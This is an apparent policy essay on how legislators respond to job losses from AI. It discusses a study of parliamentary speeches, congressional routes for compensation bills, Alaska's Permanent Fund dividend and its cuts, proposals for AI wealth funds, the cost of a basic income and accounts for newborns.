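Legislators in other countries, like those in the United States, tend to prefer other responses over compensation. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US House, between January 2023 and April 2026. They found 19,411 speeches containing words connected with AI and automation, then used Google's Gemini model to pick out the 5,317 that linked the technology to work. Gemini, which was not given the speaker's party, classified what each speech said about AI and what response it proposed. People coded 728 observations to check the model's work, and in the main sample the model agreed with the human coder 98 per cent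 of the time about which speeches were relevant.

Each speech could propose up to two kinds of response:

| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling and investing in AI | Support for firms, infrastructure | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | Worker safeguards, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, AI literacy | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income | 2.3% |

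Politicians mentioned compensation about 125 times in more than three years. About 80 of those mentions concerned income support, an average of between two and three per parliament, and the rest concerned shorter working hours. The few politicians who raised compensation were nearly all on the left, while training came up about equally often across party families.

In speeches that described AI as a threat, 53 per cent of the content concerned lost jobs and insecure incomes, but politicians proposed responses other than compensation. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the people harmed by AI may not yet form a stable enough group for parties to compete over. That fits the American evidence on hiring, since a graduate who cannot get a first job may not know that AI contributed.

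Radical-right parties, like the mainstream right, presented AI as an opportunity, although earlier research had found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. Centre-left parties saw AI about equally as a threat and an opportunity, but still leaned towards encouraging its adoption. Only the radical left clearly preferred regulation. It mentioned compensation somewhat more often than other parties did, but much less often than regulation. If the same holds for legislation, unions and centre-left parties may spend more effort on rules for AI at work than on benefits for workers it replaces.

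The 2.3 per cent probably understates support for compensation in Washington. The study covers only speeches on the House floor, so it leaves out committee hearings and the Senate, where Wyden, Kelly and Warner sit. It also ends before the largest American bills appeared. Taxes meant to discourage replacing workers are classed as regulation, so a speech in favour of taxing AI to pay displaced workers might be counted partly as regulation. Correcting for all this might multiply the figure several times and still not bring compensation near the top of the list.

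### The case against new programmes

In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Michael Solon and Phil Gramm, the former Texas senator who attacked wage insurance in 2002, argue that such programmes would do harm. They contend that earlier efforts to cushion people against economic change did little for them and raised the cost to everyone else. A new technology makes a country richer partly because it frees people to produce something else, and a benefit that keeps them out of work delays that gain. Solon and Gramm warn that new programmes could leave millions idle.

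The evidence from earlier programmes is mixed. Europe's early retirement schemes and Mathematica's evaluation of TAA support the objection, but Hyman's study of TAA and the research on wage insurance provide evidence against it.

Solon and Gramm's objection is strong against a long benefit that stops when someone takes a job, but weak against wage insurance, which starts then. Wyden's 52 weeks of benefits would stop when someone took a job, although they would be available only when jobs were scarce and a faster search would achieve less. Including wage insurance would have given Democrats a better answer to the objection.

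In support of new programmes, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the scale of job loss is no excuse for inaction. This argument is reasonable for measures that take effect only when needed, but weaker for spending large sums on training for jobs that nobody can yet identify.

NELP, a workers' rights group that has endorsed Wyden's bill, points out in *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* that bipartisan commissions have recommended improvements to unemployment insurance since 1980. It adds that each dollar of benefits generates nearly two dollars of local economic activity. That effect should be largest in a recession, when people and shops have spare capacity, but benefits could still slow the search for work, as critics complain.

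The supporters also disagree about whom to help. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. OnLabor, a labour law blog, would treat the help that Congress gave workers displaced by trade as the minimum for those displaced by AI. The Randall Commission had the same argument in 1954. The broader approach spares claimants from proving what caused their layoff, but costs more because it covers everyone who loses a job. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that very widespread displacement would need other policies as well.

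### State action

States run unemployment insurance and could improve it without Congress, but most of their AI measures have been more modest. New Jersey legislators proposed rewards for businesses that hire workers displaced by automation or offer apprenticeships in AI skills, and Utah's 2024 budget offered grants to businesses that work with state agencies on AI, according to Bloomberg Government. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have restricted the use of automated systems in decisions about staff. AI companies may leave a state that taxes them heavily, which is a reason to expect the larger sums to come from Washington.

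### Congress from January 2027

All these federal bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Blake, writing before the election, thought Wyden's bill was unlikely to get through the Finance Committee while Republicans controlled it. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, and Wyden, as the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to chair it and could schedule hearings and votes on his own proposals.

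Passing them into law is harder, and the difficulty depends on the route:

| Route | Votes needed in the House | Votes needed in the Senate | President's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | Majority | 60 to end debate, then a majority | Required |
| Budget reconciliation | Majority | Majority | Required |
| Overriding a veto | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Not required |

Democrats would need 51 senators for a majority, because a Republican vice-president would break a 50–50 tie. With 51, they would still need nine Republican votes to end debate and sixteen to override a veto. Each additional seat would lower both numbers by one. In the House, an override takes 290 votes if everyone votes, 72 more than a bare majority.

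The bills to measure AI's effects already have Republican sponsors, so they could plausibly get 60 votes in the Senate. They would need 60 because reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority, excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and that would almost certainly rule out a duty to report layoffs.

The money bills suit reconciliation better, since a tax on data centres raises revenue and an extra week of benefits costs money. Democrats extended unemployment benefits this way in March 2021. Wyden's minimum standards for the states are less certain to qualify. They would change spending, but opponents could argue that their main purpose is to regulate state programmes. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on such disputes, ruled a minimum wage increase ineligible in 2021.

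To use reconciliation, Democrats would also have to agree among themselves. NOTUS counted roughly half a dozen competing Democratic approaches to AI in August 2026, and with a narrow majority, one or two senators could block any of them. Some Democrats want to tax tokens, others data centres or company revenues, and these taxes would fall on different firms.

The president's veto is the larger obstacle. Joe Biden signed the March 2021 law, but Donald Trump will be president until January 2029. Democrats could avoid the Senate's 60-vote rule by using reconciliation or abolishing the rule, but Trump could still veto the bill. Unless he wants the money spent, they would need about a third of House Republicans and at least a dozen or so Republican senators to override him.

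Trump signed large benefits for unemployed people in 2020, when job losses were sudden and he was seeking re-election. He will also need Democratic votes for the laws that fund the government, and Congress used one of those laws to rescue the miners' pensions in 2019. Democrats could demand help for displaced workers in return, but they will have many other demands, and a threat to shut down the government over AI benefits would be hard to explain while unemployment is near 4 per cent.

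## Payments to everyone: Alaska's dividend and proposals for an AI dividend

Most compensation schemes need a rule for who has lost out, and the rule usually excludes people who never had a job. A payment to every resident needs no such rule. A new graduate gets the same amount as a machinist or a retiree, and nobody has to establish what caused a layoff. If the age of voters holds compensation back, a universal payment should be easier to pass and to keep. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend every year since 1982.

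### How Alaska came to pay everyone

In 1969 Alaska sold oil leases at Prudhoe Bay for $900 million and spent the money within a few years. By 1975 Alaskans were asking where it had gone, according to *Permanent Fund Has Been Permanent for 50 Years* (Persily, 2026). The next year they voted 75,588 to 38,518 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a fund that the legislature could invest but not spend. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, which manages the fund, records a first deposit of $734,000 in February 1977. The state constitution protects only the fund's principal. The earnings go to the state like other revenue unless a law directs them elsewhere.

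The first dividend law, passed in 1980, strongly favoured older residents. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline* describes a payment of $50 to each adult for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. An adult who had lived there since statehood would have received about $1,050 (21 × $50), a newcomer $50, and a child nothing. Equal payments came only after the US Supreme Court ruled the law unconstitutional in 1982. The legislature then gave the same amount to everyone who had lived in Alaska for six months, including children, and the first cheques, for $1,000, went out that June.

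Applicants must now have lived in Alaska for a full calendar year, and some criminal convictions disqualify them. A couple with three children gets five dividends, while a retired couple gets two. From 1983 to 2015, a formula in state law divided roughly half the fund's average yearly earnings over five years equally among recipients. The dividend ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

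The dividend does not seem to have led many people to stop working. *Establishment of the Alaska Permanent Fund*, an article on a wiki that favours such dividends, cites a study by the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, who found no significant fall in employment but a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work. The dividend is too small to live on, so this is weak evidence about how a larger payment would affect employment.

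### The vote of 1999

By 1999 Alaska's main oil fields were producing about half as much as in 1988, and the state had a gap of about $1 billion in its $2.3 billion budget. It had repealed its income tax in 1980 and had no sales tax. The Democratic governor, Tony Knowles, and most of the Republican legislature asked voters whether to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. Their plan offered dividends of at least $1,700 for two years, compared with $1,541 in 1998, and about $1,340 after that, rising with the value of the fund.

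Oil companies supplied a third of the money for the campaign in favour of the plan, according to a Reuters report in the Deseret News. The opponents were conservatives who wanted spending cuts, environmentalists who wanted higher taxes on oil, and advocates for the poor. The plan lost by 153,996 votes to 30,994, or 83 per cent to 17, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)*.

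No single age group could have produced that result. Even if every yes vote had come from the older half of voters, two-thirds of that half would still have voted no.

Alaskans gained little from refusing the plan. Dividends averaged about $1,370 from 2001 to 2015, hardly more than the plan's starting figure of $1,340. But the plan was written just before the stock market fell, so it might not have paid the promised amounts.

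### The cuts since 2016

The vote was only advisory, but for years politicians treated the dividend as untouchable. Then oil prices collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment, reducing it to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the legislature has to approve dividends each year like any other spending.

In 2018 the legislature limited annual withdrawals from the fund to about 5 per cent of its average value, and began using them to pay for government as well as dividends. It kept the old dividend formula in law but stopped following it. Keithley (2026), who campaigns for the full amount, writes in *The Friday column* that the 2026 payment would have been about $3,900 under the formula. Alaskans received $1,200, including $200 for energy costs.

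Alaska's Permanent Fund is worth $91.9 billion and sent the state $3.8 billion in its latest financial year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend as they choose, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Nearly 600,000 people qualified for the 2026 dividend, so it cost about $0.7 billion, less than a fifth of the $3.8 billion. Most of the rest pays for state government, a use of the fund's earnings that 83 per cent of voters rejected in 1999.

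The formula had protected the dividend because the payment went out automatically, and whoever stopped it would be blamed. Since 2016 legislators have had to vote to fund the dividend, as Congress had to vote to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance. The dividend also competes for money with schools, which are popular too. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 promising a full dividend and asked for about $3,000 the next year, with steep cuts to services. The legislature paid $1,606 and restored much of the spending. In 2025 he proposed about $3,900, but the dividend was $1,000, the smallest ever after inflation, according to Stone (2025), in *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*.

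Kevin McCabe, a state legislator, argues in *How does the PFD belong to you?* that people who receive dividends form a "militant ring" around the fund, and that politicians will go after the fund once the dividend is gone. But the fund has grown while the dividend has shrunk, so the limit on withdrawals seems to be protecting it reasonably well so far.

### Which Alaskans want the dividend

A June 2021 poll for the Alaska House Majority (2021) asked 401 registered voters whether the constitution should guarantee the dividend. It then asked the same question supposing that the guarantee would mean deeper spending cuts, or a new sales or income tax.

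| Age | Guarantee the dividend | If it meant spending cuts | If it meant a new tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 66% | 38% | 46% |
| 35–44 | 71% | 53% | 40% |
| 45–54 | 72% | 55% | 41% |
| 55–64 | 60% | 47% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 57% | 48% | 43% |
| All voters | 65% | 48% | 42% |

Every age group supported the guarantee. Older people supported it least, though each group is small enough that a ten-point difference could be chance. An AARP survey of its Alaska members points the same way. They favoured capping the dividend to protect state services by 15 points, and by more among older and richer members. The age difference makes sense, since a cut of $2,700 per person takes $5,400 from a retired couple and $13,500 from a couple with three children. AARP's members also favoured a graduated income tax, which falls mainly on people who are still earning.

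Party mattered more than age once the question named a cost. Among Republicans, support for the guarantee was 71 per cent with no cost named, 62 per cent if it meant cuts and 37 per cent if it meant a tax. Among Democrats, the figures were 42, 23 and 49 per cent. A legislature that needs votes from both parties would therefore lose some of them whether it paid for the dividend with cuts or with a tax.

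Alaskans can sound more willing to pay a tax when the alternative is losing the dividend altogether. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, polled Alaskan voters in 2017. In its *Alaska Statewide Voter Telephone Survey* (2022), 55 per cent preferred paying a tax and keeping the dividend, and 31 per cent preferred losing the dividend and avoiding the tax. In the same poll, 73 per cent favoured paying dividends to millionaires too, so Alaskans do appear to like that everyone gets one. But when asked in 2025 how to spend an extra $100 million, they preferred schools to a larger dividend by 54 to 38 per cent, according to Katz-Brown's *Oil Taxes, Rural Subsistence, Public School Funding*.

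### Shares in AI companies

Several proposals in 2026 would treat AI companies somewhat as Alaska treated oil. The largest, Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would give the public half the shares of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member independent commission would run the fund. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American $1,000 a year, Fortune (2026) reports. The government would also get votes and board seats, according to his Senate office's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*.

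OpenAI has made its own proposal for a public wealth fund, to which it would donate shares, and Anthropic is not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Donald Trump said in June that a public partnership with the AI companies would be "a beautiful thing", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. His support matters because he could veto anything else Democrats pass. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for Trump's idea existed.

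The investor Brad Gerstner prefers smaller, voluntary contributions of shares, which the government would distribute to the public, according to *Socialists want to turn AI into a $7B slush fund* (Moynihan, 2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne calls for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

These plans might take longer to pay people than Alaska's did. Alaska's royalties arrived as cash, and even so more than five years passed between the 1976 vote and the first cheque. Young technology companies rarely pay dividends, so to hand out 5 per cent of its value each year, Sanders's fund might have to sell up to $350 billion of shares, which could lower their price. His estimate also depends on current valuations, so if AI shares halved in value, the payment would too.

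Prospect also notes that the government would be in the awkward position of regulating the companies whose profits paid for its cheques. Dividends have not made Alaskans protective of the oil industry, since 61 per cent wanted higher oil taxes in the 2025 poll. Prospect also asks what an AI fund would be for. Norway's fund supports its welfare state, while Alaska's began by paying dividends and now mostly pays for government. A federal fund could easily make the same shift, since Congress is also short of money.

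### What 1,000 dollars a month would cost

None of these plans would pay enough to live on. A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, usually every adult, whether or not they work. Americans often discuss $1,000 a month, which for 267 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. That is about twice what Social Security cost in 2025, roughly $1.6 trillion.

A small tax on AI companies' revenue would not come close:

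| Source of money | Raises per year | Per adult per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% tax on $500 billion of AI revenue | $15 billion | $56 |
| 3% tax on $1 trillion of AI revenue | $30 billion | $112 |
| 5% of a $7 trillion fund | $350 billion | $1,311 |
| Needed for $1,000 a month | $3,204 billion | $12,000 |

The revenue figures are only illustrative. To pay for the whole scheme, a 3 per cent tax would need about $107 trillion of revenue, more than three times the size of the US economy. A fund paying out 5 per cent a year would have to be worth $64 trillion, about nine times Sanders's estimate. Paying every adult would cost 267 times as much as paying $1,000 a month to a million unemployed graduates. The smaller programme would cost $12 billion a year, which the 3 per cent tax could cover at the lower revenue figure.

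The $3.2 trillion overstates the burden in one respect, because most people would both pay the tax and receive the payment. Americans report very roughly $16 trillion of income a year on their tax returns, so an extra income tax of 20 per cent would cover the cost if nobody worked less. An adult earning $30,000 would pay $6,000 and get $12,000. Someone earning $60,000 would break even, and someone earning $100,000 would lose a net $8,000. Most adults earn less than $60,000, so by this arithmetic most would gain, including many retirees.

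### Who supports a basic income

Older Americans are the most opposed to a basic income. In a 2018 Gallup and Northeastern University poll, 48 per cent of respondents favoured one for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Support was about half in most age groups but 38 per cent among people aged 66 and over, according to SciPol's *Gallup poll*. It was 65 per cent among Democrats and 28 per cent among Republicans. In an August 2020 Pew Research Center poll, 45 per cent favoured giving all adult citizens $1,000 a month. Two-thirds of people under 30 supported this, while 72 per cent of those aged 65 and over were against it.

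Older people may suspect that a basic income would replace the benefits they have. The average retired worker receives about $2,000 a month from Social Security, so replacing that with $1,000 a month would halve it. They already have something close to a basic income, on better terms than anyone is proposing for the young. Many also worked for decades to qualify, and may dislike giving money to people who have not. These polls cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

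The 2016 European Social Survey asked people about a basic income that would be funded by taxes and replace many other benefits. Support ranged from about a third in Norway to 80 per cent in Lithuania. Haglin, Jordan and Ferguson, in *They're Coming for You!*, review studies of this survey and report more support on the left and in countries that spend less on social programmes. People with generous benefits have more to lose from replacing them. One of the studies found that workers in routine jobs, which are easier to automate, wanted more redistribution but were no more supportive of a basic income.

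Haglin and colleagues also surveyed 3,600 Americans in 2019. Democrats mostly liked the idea whether or not they feared for their jobs, while Republicans who expected to lose their jobs to automation were somewhat more favourable than other Republicans. The main analysis excluded students, retirees and the unemployed, so it omits the oldest voters and many of the young people who cannot find work.

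Support falls when a question names a tax because people then compare what they would receive with what they would pay, and they often overestimate their own tax bill. In the 2018 poll, most supporters wanted companies that benefit from AI to pay for the scheme, but fewer than half were willing to pay higher taxes themselves. In 2016, 77 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a basic income after a campaign in which opponents concentrated on the cost. Giving people shares in AI companies is easier to support, since voters would not expect to pay for them. In a poll reported in July 2026, most Americans thought AI companies should hand over half their stock (Tilo 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*).

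### Accounts for newborn children

Congress has passed one payment that goes to young children rather than retirees. Under the July 2025 tax law, the Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for every American citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track the US stock market, and families and employers can add up to a combined $5,000 a year. The child normally cannot withdraw anything before the year they turn 18.

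About 3.6 million children are born in the US each year, so the $1,000 deposits should cost roughly $14 billion over four years. The deduction for people over 65 in the same law costs about $90 billion over the same period, more than six times as much, and its recipients get the money now. If the accounts grow by 5 per cent a year after inflation, each deposit will be worth about $2,400 after 18 years.

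Newborns cannot vote, but the accounts were cheap and carried the president's name, and Republicans could present them as a way to make every child a shareholder. Democrats had proposed similar accounts with larger deposits for poorer children. The Republican version deposits the same amount for each child, so children whose families can afford to add to it will gain the most. The oldest recipients will turn 18 in 2043, and people now in their twenties get nothing.
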